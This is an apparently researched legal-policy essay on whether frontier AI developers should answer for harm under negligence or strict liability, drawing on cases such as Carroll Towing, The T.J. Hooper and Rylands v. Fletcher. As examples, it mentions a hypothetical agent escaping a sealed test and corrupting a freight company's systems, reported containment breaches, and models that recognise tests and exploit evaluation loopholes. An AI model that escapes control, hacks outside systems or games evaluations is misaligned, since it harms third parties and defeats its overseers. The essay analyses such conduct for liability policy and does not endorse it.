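# Reasonable Care or Strict Liability: Standards of Care for Frontier AI Developers

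## What is the difference between judging a developer's care and judging the outcome?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models answer questions, write software and, as "agents", carry out long computer tasks with little human direction. If a model injures someone or damages property, the victim can sue its developer in tort, the body of law on civil wrongs other than breach of contract. A court applying negligence examines the developer's conduct and orders payment only if the developer failed to take reasonable care, whereas a court applying strict liability orders payment because the model caused the harm, however careful the developer was.

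American tort law is mostly state law, and judges make most of it case by case, though legislatures can change it by statute. It is meant to compensate injured people, deter harmful conduct and sometimes punish it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

The group of companies at issue is small. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as examples. Statutes often define the group by revenue or by the computing power used in training. Ramakrishnan notes that most earlier legal writing on AI liability dealt with narrow systems, such as the software that drives a car. A frontier model is trained on much of the text on the internet, and people may then use it for programming, research assistance or customer service, so it is much harder for its developer to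 foresee how it might cause harm.

### A test that goes wrong

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests how well its new agent can find weaknesses in software. It runs the agent in a sealed environment and takes every precaution that the leading companies take, including human monitors and an outside review of the set-up. The agent finds a previously unknown flaw in the containment software, reaches the internet and corrupts a freight company's booking system. The freight company, which has never bought anything from the developer, spends $4 million on repairs.

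Similar events have happened. Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken containment and hacked other companies, and found no clear legal answer on who was liable.

### What the freight company has to prove

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff ordinarily has to prove duty, breach, injury and causation. The developer must have owed the freight company a duty of care and breached it, usually by acting carelessly, and the freight company must have suffered an injury that the law recognises. Causation has two parts, as the Congressional Research Service explains: the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them was direct enough, which typically means that the developer could reasonably have anticipated that sort of harm.

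Strict liability removes the need to prove breach, which also simplifies the proof of causation. Under negligence, the freight company must identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and then show that this precaution would have stopped the agent. Under strict liability, it need only trace the damage to the agent. Even that can be hard. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved.

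Both standards require a recognised injury, and the freight company's claim could fail on that point. Courts have been reluctant to hear negligence suits over purely economic losses such as lost revenue. The company can recover if a judge regards the corrupted bookings as damaged property, but it may get nothing if the judge sees only lost business. Ramakrishnan describes a similar case, in which a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. Existing negligence doctrine offers no remedy because the developer's duty of care does not extend to that kind of loss. Moving to strict liability would not provide one unless judges or legislators also widened the kinds of loss that count.

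### The range of standards

Negligence and strict liability are two of several liability standards, which the table lists from the easiest on the developer to the harshest.

| Standard | What the court asks | The freight company's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Did the developer mean to cause the damage? | Fails |
| Recklessness | Did the developer know of a serious risk of escape and consciously disregard it? | Fails, unless records show that managers ignored a warning |
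| Negligence | Would a reasonable developer have done more? | Probably fails |
| Product defect | Did the developer sell a product, and was it defective? | Fails, because the developer sold nothing |
| Strict liability with defences | Did the agent cause the damage, and does a defence apply? | Succeeds, if the law puts such tests under strict liability |
| Absolute liability | Did the agent cause the damage? | Succeeds |

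Intent and recklessness depend on what people at the company knew and wanted. A developer does not intend damage just because the agent pursued a goal of its own. A plaintiff who can prove intent or recklessness has a better chance of winning punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation.

A developer can be negligent without a bad state of mind, but risky conduct alone is not negligence. Fathom, an AI policy organisation, gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but usually not negligent, although speeding at night along a winding residential road could well be. Courts decide whether conduct was negligent by weighing the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of further precautions. Falling below industry standards is strong evidence of negligence. Meeting them is a good defence but not a complete one, and the table includes "probably" because a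 court may find that the whole industry was doing too little.

Sources disagree about how to classify product liability. The Congressional Research Service presents it as a prominent example of strict liability, because the buyer of a defective product need not prove that the seller was careless. van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that varies by state. Their description fits better for software design, where a plaintiff often shows a defect by pointing to a feasible, safer design, which is close to asking what a careful developer would have done. The doctrine depends on a sale. Ramakrishnan points out that even if courts treated AI models as products, it would not cover models in internal use, stolen models or many openly released models. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product.

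Strict liability in the fuller sense covers activities that remain highly dangerous even when done carefully. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. Each must pay for any injury that results, even after taking reasonable precautions, but can still raise defences, for instance that the victim knowingly accepted the danger. Absolute liability would remove even those defences. Holmes, in his nineteenth-century study *The Common Law*, described the extreme view that a person "acts at his peril always", but rules called strict liability usually don't go that far.

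Of all these, Ramakrishnan concludes, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

In practice, negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the residual risk, the risk that remains after a developer has taken reasonable care. Suppose that one test in a thousand goes wrong despite reasonable precautions, costing outsiders an average of $4 million. The expected loss is then $4,000 per test. Under negligence the outsiders bear that loss, and under strict liability the developer does. The more risk careful testing can remove, the less the choice of standard matters. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that testing can remove nearly all of it. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer may run the accepted tests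 and still miss a dangerous capability.

### Why "best efforts" is not quite the test

"Best-efforts standard" is a convenient label for any rule that judges conduct, and "outcome-based standard" for any rule that bases liability on the harm and its cause. But "best efforts" is a contract term. Trans-Lex's *Best efforts undertakings*, part of a University of Cologne collection of commercial-law principles, says that a party who promises best efforts must do what can be expected of a reasonable party of the same kind in the same circumstances. An English court held in 1911 that such a party must, "broadly speaking, leave no stone unturned", though within the limits of reason. Outside a contract there is no promise to interpret. In everyday use the phrase means that someone honestly did their best, and English judges rejected that as a defence in 1837.

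In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, the defendant, Menlove, had built a haystack near the edge of his land. Badly stacked hay can heat up and ignite by itself, and people repeatedly warned him of the danger over five weeks. He had insurance on his stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The stack burst into flames, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages.

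After the jury found against Menlove, his lawyers asked for a new trial. They argued that the jury should have considered whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and that if he had, he should not have to answer for "the misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal refused. He said that individual judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and he kept the standard of the caution that a person of ordinary prudence would observe. Later writers often credit the case with inventing the reasonable person, although some earlier judges had used the same test. In 1850, the highest court in Massachusetts adopted ordinary care and prudence as its standard in a suit against a man who had hit another in the eye with a stick while separating two fighting dogs.

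An AI developer that worked day and night on safety, and sincerely believed its containment would hold, is still negligent if a competent frontier developer would have spotted the flaw. The standard is that of a frontier developer because professionals must meet the standards of their profession. Tindal gave the example of a chemist who leaves together ingredients that are harmless apart but liable to ignite when combined. He had no doubt that a neighbour whose property was damaged could sue.

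### Obligations of means and of result

Civil-law countries, whose private law rests on codes, make a similar distinction in contract law between obligations of means and obligations of result. A party under an obligation of means must take due care in trying to reach a goal, while a party under an obligation of result must reach it. *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, traces the distinction to the French scholar Demogue at the beginning of the twentieth century. The standard example of an obligation of means, repeated in Lando's *Non-Performance (Breach) of Contracts* (2004), is that of a doctor, who must treat the patient with professional skill but has performed the contract even if the patient stays ill. Lando's other example, which is closer to AI, is a supplier who delivers a computer with a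 program. The supplier is strictly liable for defects in the hardware but owes only best efforts on the software, unless it has guaranteed what the software will do.

The UNIDROIT Principles, an international set of model contract rules published with official comment in the Unilex database, contain both a duty to achieve a specific result and a duty of best efforts. A distributor who promises 15,000 sales in a year and makes 13,000 has failed in the first duty. A distributor who promises best efforts to expand sales has to advertise, visit customers and do whatever else a reasonable distributor would, but doesn't have to reach a particular sales figure.

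The distinction also affects who has to prove what. OHADAC's *Duty to achieve a result and duty of best efforts*, a commentary on proposed common business rules for the Caribbean, explains that the disappointed party need only show that the result was not achieved under an obligation of result, but must show a lack of care under an obligation of means, which is harder. Some civil codes take a middle course, presuming fault but letting the other party escape liability by proving that it was diligent.

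Ramakrishnan proposes something similar for AI within negligence law. When a model plainly malfunctions, the plaintiff's case could go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a bolder version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful. That might help the freight company, which can't observe how the developer works, nearly as much as strict liability would. But the company would still lose to a developer that took good precautions and kept good records of them.

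### People who never agreed to anything

In contract law, high risk is a reason for the milder duty. The official comment on the UNIDROIT Principles gives the example of a space agency that agrees to launch a satellite into orbit although 22% of past launches have failed. Nobody can expect the agency to guarantee success, so it owes only the diligence that such launches require. The satellite's owner knows the risk and can insure against it, bargain over the price or decide not to launch. The freight company had no such choice, so in tort a high risk that care cannot remove counts in favour of strict liability.

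Users of a model have a contract with its developer, and the terms may limit what they can claim. Strangers can sue only in tort. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. Strangers may also be the main victims of the gravest harms. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says the danger begins during development, when a model could escape control, or thieves could steal it and use it to speed up work on weapons. Either could happen before the model has any customers.

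AI also benefits people who don't pay for it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it lets courts consider those benefits, whereas strict liability may lead developers to hold back useful capabilities.

### Liability after harm, regulation before it

Both standards of liability apply only after someone has suffered harm. In the invented case, the freight company has no claim for damages until its systems fail, however reckless the test was. A regulator can act earlier. An agency could have required a licence for the test, set rules for containment, inspected the test site and fined the developer for breaking the rules, even if the agent had never got out.

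Tort law has the advantage of already being in place. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in an AI policy newsletter, calls it "ambient", meaning that it applies unless a law says otherwise. Regulation of frontier AI is newer and less extensive. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices mandatory.

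When courts wait for harm before judging a developer's care, they set the standard of care late. Fathom gives the example of a juror who must decide whether an AI company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed drastically. Under strict liability, the juror would not have to decide this. Regulation would settle the question in advance if the rules kept up with the technology and the companies did not capture the agency that writes them.

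Regulation also affects how courts judge negligence. Courts often treat violating a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and sometimes as conclusive evidence. Compliance helps the developer but does not protect it completely, unless a legislature has created a safe harbour, a rule that shields developers who meet stated conditions. Under strict liability, compliance would not help at all without such a rule.

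Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort if they had to choose. The threat of damages cannot give a company a financial reason to avoid a harm that would cost more than the company is worth. Some harms, such as election interference, may also leave nobody with an injury or damaged property to sue over.

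## How do courts decide what care is reasonable when a technology is new?

In a negligence case over a frontier model, a jury must decide what a reasonable developer would have done, usually without an earlier verdict about a similar model. Courts faced the same problem with harbour barges and ships' radios, and lawyers would use the methods from those cases against an AI developer.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

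The best-known statement of the cost-benefit approach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a sunken barge. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New York, decided the case.

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug readjusted its lines carelessly, and the whole row broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and the barge sank. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the attendant who looked after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before. The owner wanted full compensation, and Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had been careless too.

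Earlier courts had disagreed about whether a barge owner was at fault when the bargee was absent. Hand explained that no general rule was possible, because an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the severity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

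He put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that the danger was greater in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges in and out. But he also accepted that the bargee had to go ashore at times, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking, but none of the loss from the collision.

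California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is a way of making that judgment explicit, but juries do not normally hear it.

### The test applied to a safety budget

Suppose that a model could cause a loss of $1,000 million, and that its developer can choose among four levels of safety spending.

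| Safety spending | Chance of harm | Expected loss | Cost of this step | Expected loss avoided by this step | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100m | – | – | $100m |
| $20m | 5% | $50m | $20m | $50m | $70m |
| $40m | 2% | $20m | $20m | $30m | $60m |
| $65m | 1% | $10m | $25m | $10m | $75m |

The steps to $20 million and $40 million each save more than they cost. The step to $65 million costs $25 million and saves only $10 million, so the due-care level, the precaution a court would require, is $40 million.

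Each increase in spending has to be compared with the further loss it avoids. Spending $65 million avoids $90 million of expected loss, but the first $40 million avoids $80 million of that, so the remaining $25 million avoids only $10 million.

If the developer spent only $20 million and the harm occurred, the plaintiff could point to the next $20 million of precautions, which would have cut the chance of harm from 5% to 2% and so prevented three in five such accidents. That helps the plaintiff prove causation, which in a civil case requires showing only that the precautions would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If the developer spent $40 million, the due-care level, and the harm occurred anyway, it was not negligent, and the victims bear the whole $1,000 million loss.

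### What the rest of the industry does

A developer without good figures for costs and risks will probably argue that it did what its competitors did. Hand dealt with that defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the barge case.

In March 1928 a gale off New Jersey caught two tugs, each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York, and each tow lost its last barge. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater that day after a morning radio forecast of increasing winds. The evening forecast was worse. The masters of the two tugs heard neither forecast because the only radios on board were their own, which did not work. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios.

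Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence. But an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so courts must in the end decide what is required. For some precautions, he wrote, "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The court did not have to go that far to decide the case, because the industry had no settled custom about radios. Some owners had thought radios necessary, and the court could say that they were right "and the others too slack". A radio was cheap and fairly reliable. It also mattered that a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges could hardly manoeuvre and had no other way to learn about the weather.

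Courts still give custom some weight. In the *Anna C* case, Hand cited an 1843 decision that held a schooner's owners liable for leaving nobody aboard in Provincetown Harbor, although that was the custom there. But he left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and thought custom might properly settle that question.

Under the reasoning in the tug case, one AI developer's safeguard can become evidence against developers that lack it. Ramakrishnan mentions monitoring that detects strong signs of mental distress in users. Several developers have installed it, and one that hasn't would have to explain why. He suggests that legislatures could go further and impose extra damages, and personal liability for directors, when a developer causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable rival was using.

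The argument is weaker for safeguards that are still being researched, since a radio was a finished product that any owner could buy. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi thinks that a reasonable developer would have to know commonly used techniques but would not have to adopt cutting-edge research, especially where it is not well established in practice. Many of the most important safeguards for frontier models fall somewhere between common techniques and cutting-edge research.

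### Statutes and published standards

Legislatures can take part of the question away from the jury by passing safety statutes. Courts sometimes treat a violation of such a statute as conclusive proof of breach, a doctrine called negligence per se. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts do so when the statute was meant to protect people from the sort of harm that occurred.

The tug case also illustrates this limit. A federal statute on ship radios required a transmitter but not a receiver. Hand set it aside because its purpose was to let ships call for help, not to give them weather reports. The same problem could arise under the state laws that require frontier developers to publish their safety protocols. Because a person injured by a model is complaining about the model rather than a missing document, a court might decide that a breach of the publication duty has no bearing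 on the claim.

Voluntary standards can also matter. The most prominent American one is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that such frameworks already have potential legal force, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and can use a published standard to determine what practice is reasonable.

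That is right as a matter of doctrine, but the NIST framework is hard to use in this way. Choi points out that it lists broad aims, such as safety, fairness and privacy, and leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". The framework also acknowledges that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure these things. A jury can tell whether a tug had a working radio, but it would have much more trouble telling whether a company had managed its risks in line with a set of principles, unless the company had made no serious attempt to do so.

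### Who can explain the evidence

In a technical case, jurors depend on expert witnesses to tell them what a competent firm would have done. The tug case had unusually good expert evidence because masters from the tows that took shelter testified. They had formed their opinions on the water that day, before any lawsuit, and Hand remarked that courts rarely get such evidence from impartial experts.

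Plaintiffs in AI cases may struggle to find independent expert witnesses. Former employees of the frontier companies founded, and still largely staff, many of the leading independent organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to assume that many of these people own shares in their old employers and have friends there. Their organisations also depend on the companies' voluntary cooperation for access to models. Academics, too, have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. A plaintiff might therefore obtain all the relevant documents and still find nobody able and willing to explain them to a jury.

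### Choi's case for judging the builders

Choi argues that the law should focus on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. He thinks rules that focus on the technology let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. His examples include the EU's AI Act, which ties oversight to technical features such as training compute, and product liability, which depends on whether the product has unsafe features.

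A negligence court would examine how carefully the people who developed an AI system had worked, and it could adjust its expectations to each job. It might compare model designers to people with the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, and training-data cleaners to high-school or college graduates. Employers share liability for their employees' negligence, so the company would usually pay. Choi warns that companies might try to avoid this by giving the work to independent contractors.

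He gives little weight to the excuse that a model acted unpredictably. A developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls is probably responsible for the resulting harm if the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact harm was not.

Choi is less sure how much care to demand. Reasonable care works well when a field shares norms, but software engineers have argued for decades about what good practice is. He therefore considers customary care, the standard that courts use for doctors and lawyers. The jury may then ask only whether the defendant departed from an established practice in the profession. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of medicine has taken due care, even if most doctors strongly disagree with it.

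This gives up much of what the tug owners' case established, since jurors could no longer find a whole profession too lax. Choi sees two offsetting benefits. Experts would have to state in open court what the industry's practice is, and developers would still be liable for practices that anyone can see are unacceptable. He would like someone to compile a list of the worst practices in AI development, as organisations have begun to do in cybersecurity.

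Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) is more cautious. It argues that an occupation deserves the professional standard if it meets three conditions: the work depends on subjective judgment, that judgment carries a high risk of bad outcomes, and society cannot do without the service. AI development meets the second condition. It meets the first only in part, because most of the discretion lies in early choices about the learning algorithm, its settings and the training data. It did not meet the third, because AI had not yet become essential in the way that other software had. Choi concluded that strict liability suited AI best in the immediate term, and that courts should later move to ordinary reasonable care where experts agree and to customary care where they do not.

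The essay, by contrast, calls fault the default and the starting point. The two positions are compatible only if the essay describes where the law should end up, which leaves open what courts should do in the meantime. Using customary care as the standard also looks risky in an industry this small. Frontier AI custom would come from about five competing companies, all of them potential defendants, whereas medical custom comes from very many practitioners, most of whom have no stake in any particular lawsuit.

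### What makes the test hard for frontier AI

New York Harbor had a long record of barges breaking loose, but nobody has a comparable record of models escaping from a test or helping someone build a weapon. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) describes expert views ranging from the belief that catastrophe is probable and imminent to the belief that such fears are overblown.

Disagreement on that scale can decide a case. If the true chances of harm in the worked example are a tenth of those in the table, none of the safety spending pays for itself, and the due-care level is zero. If they are three times those in the table, even the last $25 million is worth spending, and the due-care level is $65 million. Each side could probably find a qualified expert to support its figure. The problem is smaller for frequent harms to users, because a developer can count incidents in its own records.

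Practice is also unsettled, although Choi sees some grounds for optimism. Commercial developers all use data-driven machine learning, the most capable models share a narrow set of designs, and the community that builds them is small. They may therefore agree on standard methods more easily than software developers in general did. Courts will be slow to help. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable tort claims settle, which produces no precedent, and that the rest can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. By then the developer may have retired the model and the testing methods at issue.

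With so few companies to compare, an industry custom may be no more than the choices of one or two rivals. Custom can also become less careful over time. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that competition can spread carelessness, because one company's shortcuts weaken the others' reasons for being careful. If every frontier developer shortened its testing in the same year, the shorter period would become the custom, and a plaintiff would have to rely on Hand's principle that a whole industry can lag.

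Developers hold most of the evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that they reveal too little about their testing and governance for outsiders to verify their safety claims or assign liability. The models themselves are also opaque, and Geistfeld writes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that this has led many tort scholars to conclude that negligence will ordinarily be infeasible to prove.

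That conclusion may confuse the developer's conduct with the model's computation. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to explain what the developer did wrong, not how the network computed its output. Choi draws here on David Lehr and Paul Ohm, who argue that the process of building a black-box algorithm need not itself be a black box. Engineers choose data, run tests and approve releases, and they can describe these steps under questioning. The model's opacity is a bigger obstacle to proving causation, because the plaintiff has to show that a different choice would have changed the model's behaviour.

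### Precautions that nobody has tried

Weil raises the most serious objection to negligence in this field. He expects courts to consider only a narrow range of precautions. If someone runs over a pedestrian in an SUV, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build its system at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe.

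Weil's earlier article describes a company that does all the standard training, testing and evaluation before releasing a model. Someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil thought the company would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Waiting for better methods might have been the responsible course, but it is not an established precaution.

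Ramakrishnan replies that deciding to release a model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 decision of Pennsylvania's highest court, which described a drug company's duty as ranging from giving warnings to taking a drug off the market. A company breaches that duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also cites the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there.

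On this view, driving is a special case. Social norms permit pointless car trips, but no such norm permits a company to release a model that may behave dangerously in ways the company cannot predict. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer who told a jury it had no means of reducing the risk would invite punitive damages. In every case he found involving a claim about dangerously misaligned behaviour, the developer argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, not that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

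Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about what the law allows, because Hand's formula has no exception for delay. The developer that has already spent $40 million still faces a 2% chance of causing the $1,000 million loss. If three more months of testing would reduce that chance to 0.5%, the delay would avoid $15 million of expected loss. If it would cost the company and its future users only $12 million altogether, releasing on schedule would be negligent.

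Weil may still be right about what courts will do. The cricket club in *Bolton v. Stone* won because the risk was so small. A widely useful model would rarely fail the "too harmful to be used by anyone" test. Courts sometimes rule that a defendant owes no duty when the complaint is only that it made a product. Ramakrishnan himself thinks judges may need to dismiss many claims over capabilities that serve both attackers and defenders.

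The other obstacle is proof, because a plaintiff who argues that the developer should have tested for three more months must show what those tests would have found. Arguing instead that the developer should never have released the model avoids this difficulty, since there would have been no harm without the release, but the plaintiff must then persuade the court that the release was unreasonable despite the model's benefits to other people. The claim is most promising when the developer's own staff had identified the specific danger and asked for more time.

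### Inferring carelessness from the model's behaviour

Under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine, some plaintiffs would not need to find an expert witness. If a plaintiff showed an obvious malfunction, the jury could find the developer negligent on that evidence alone, but would not have to.

Negligence law already has a rule of this kind, called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". One version applies when the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this version is of little use here, because control does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Another version asks whether the accident is of a type that ordinarily results from negligence. He wants courts to develop this second version, which is similar to an existing product liability rule for products that clearly malfunction.

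Much depends on what counts as a malfunction, and he offers two definitions that courts could use separately or together. A model malfunctions if it acts much as a human agent would and its conduct would be a serious and harmful legal wrong, such as a crime, if a human had done it. It also malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or of third parties. A chatbot would malfunction if it encouraged a user to commit suicide, or if it told a psychotic user that he is right to think his mother is plotting to kill him.

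The reasoning is that such behaviour suggests the developer either failed to run a test that would have revealed the tendency, or knew about the tendency and released the model anyway. Ramakrishnan believes that most of these plaintiffs could find evidence of negligence if they looked long enough. He worries that the cost and uncertainty of looking reduce what they can get in a settlement, and may deter some from suing.

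Plaintiffs who need less evidence may uncover less of it, which is a possible drawback because lawsuits have exposed dangerous corporate conduct in other industries. Ramakrishnan answers that plaintiffs would still have a reason to investigate, because proof of bad conduct can bring punitive damages. The early suits against OpenAI contain detailed allegations about rushed safety testing. He also thinks it is arguably wrong to make someone with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit.

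Geistfeld, the reporter (lead drafter) of a project on civil liability for AI, writes in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) that harm caused by AI is not necessarily a malfunction. Consumers who have received an adequate warning of a product's inherent dangers do not expect it to be free of all risk. His subject is product liability, but the point also applies to negligence.

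The inference from harm to negligence is stronger when carelessness is common. In the worked example, a developer that spends nothing has a 10% chance of causing harm, and one that spends $40 million has a 2% chance. If half of all developers spend nothing and the other half take due care, five out of six harms come from the careless ones, and a jury would be right to suspect negligence. If only one developer in ten is careless, the proportion falls to about 36%, and most harms come from companies that did what the law required. Extreme misbehaviour is better evidence of negligence than harm alone, because careful testing ought to make it much rarer. But a popular chatbot holds so many conversations that even a very low failure rate will produce some extreme cases.

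### Could developers' own frameworks become the measure?

Many frontier developers now publish safety frameworks that describe which risks they test for and how they will respond to any they find. In lawsuits, both sides already cite a company's own procedures. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company answered that the model had passed thorough testing before its release, and cited its published safety scorecard. Ramakrishnan reports that several complaints against OpenAI allege it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. Those plaintiffs are using the company's original plan as a measure of what it should have done.

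A developer's framework is unlikely to become the legal measure of care by itself. Hand wrote that an industry "never may set its own tests", and the objection is stronger for a single company. If each developer's framework set its own legal duty, the company with the weakest framework would have the lightest duty. Menlove's lawyers made a similar argument when they asked the court to judge him by his own intelligence.

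Frameworks can still be important evidence. A developer whose framework names a risk will find it difficult to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues make this point about misuse, which many frontier companies openly acknowledge is possible. If most frameworks contain the same safeguard, it begins to look like an industry custom, and a developer that leaves it out will have to explain why.

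Promises may also create duties. Several developers have made voluntary commitments to governments to guard against dangerous behaviour by their models. Ramakrishnan argues that estoppel should prevent them from denying that they owe such care. Ordinarily, a person who invokes estoppel must have acted on the promise, and few victims could say that they had. He answers that governments obtained the commitments partly on the public's behalf, and may have held back from regulating because of them. He admits that this would extend the existing doctrine.

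Anthropic proposed a version of the idea in a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, which Weil quotes. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of "best practices or relevant standards" and the shortfall materially contributed to the harm. Even under this proposal, a court would compare the protocol with an outside standard. Weil objects that this standard may be too low, citing the letter's own description of AI safety as a young field whose best practices are still a subject of original research.

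Using frameworks as evidence may also lead companies to write them more vaguely. Plaintiffs can identify a breach more easily when a developer has promised to test every model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons than when it has promised "appropriate measures," so a cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording. Developers have less freedom to be vague where a statute, such as California's or New York's, specifies the risks that a published protocol must address.

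## When does the law make someone pay despite taking care, and could that reach frontier AI?

American courts make defendants pay even if they took care in three situations: when their activity is abnormally dangerous, when their product is defective, and when their employee commits a tort at work. Lawyers have proposed extending each rule to frontier AI. The proposals fit best when a developer runs a dangerous model itself, and much less well when it offers a general-purpose model to the public.

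### A flooded mine and the rule for dangerous activities

The modern law of dangerous activities began with an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not been careless and was not liable for the carelessness of independent contractors, but he still had to pay. Justice Blackburn reasoned that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". In the House of Lords, then the highest court, Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

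When deciding whether someone must pay despite taking care, American courts now look at how dangerous the activity is, whether or not anything escapes from land. An AI agent's escape from a sealed test therefore would not be decisive, even though it resembles water escaping from a reservoir. The courts take their tests from the Restatements, summaries of American law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers. A Restatement binds a court only if the court adopts it.

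Section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977) lists six factors that a court weighs together to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. The judge, rather than the jury, makes this decision, as Weil explained in an AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The table applies the factors to two things a frontier developer does.

| Section 520 factor | Training and testing a model in-house | Releasing the model |
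|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk of some harm to people or property | Disputed, though agents have escaped from tests | Likely for small harms, because so many people use it |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | High only for some models, such as those able to attack critical infrastructure | The same |
| Inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care | Disputed | Favours strict liability, since no known safeguard stops all misuse |
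| Activity not in common usage | Favours strict liability, since few companies do it | Favours the developer, and more so as models spread |
| Activity inappropriate to the place | Little bearing, since a model can do damage wherever it can connect | Little bearing |
| Value to the community outweighed by the danger | Disputed | Favours the developer for most models |

Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, sets only two requirements for strict liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A common activity therefore never qualifies, however dangerous it is. The activity's location and its value to the community are no longer separate factors.

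### Can care remove the risk?

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) bases his argument for strict liability on the risk that remains even when people take care. "Ultrahazardous" is an older term for abnormally dangerous. Blasting can throw debris somewhere unexpected, and nuclear waste stays hazardous, whatever precautions people take. Porcaro finds the same kind of risk in developers' own descriptions of their models. The models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computer systems, and their guardrails are bound to be imperfect because the models accept free-form input and behave unpredictably. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciphering cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care was.

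His main example, an OpenAI test in which a model breached several outside services, supports his argument less than it seems to. He says the test had few safeguards. If better safeguards would have contained the model, the accident shows carelessness, and negligence law can deal with it.

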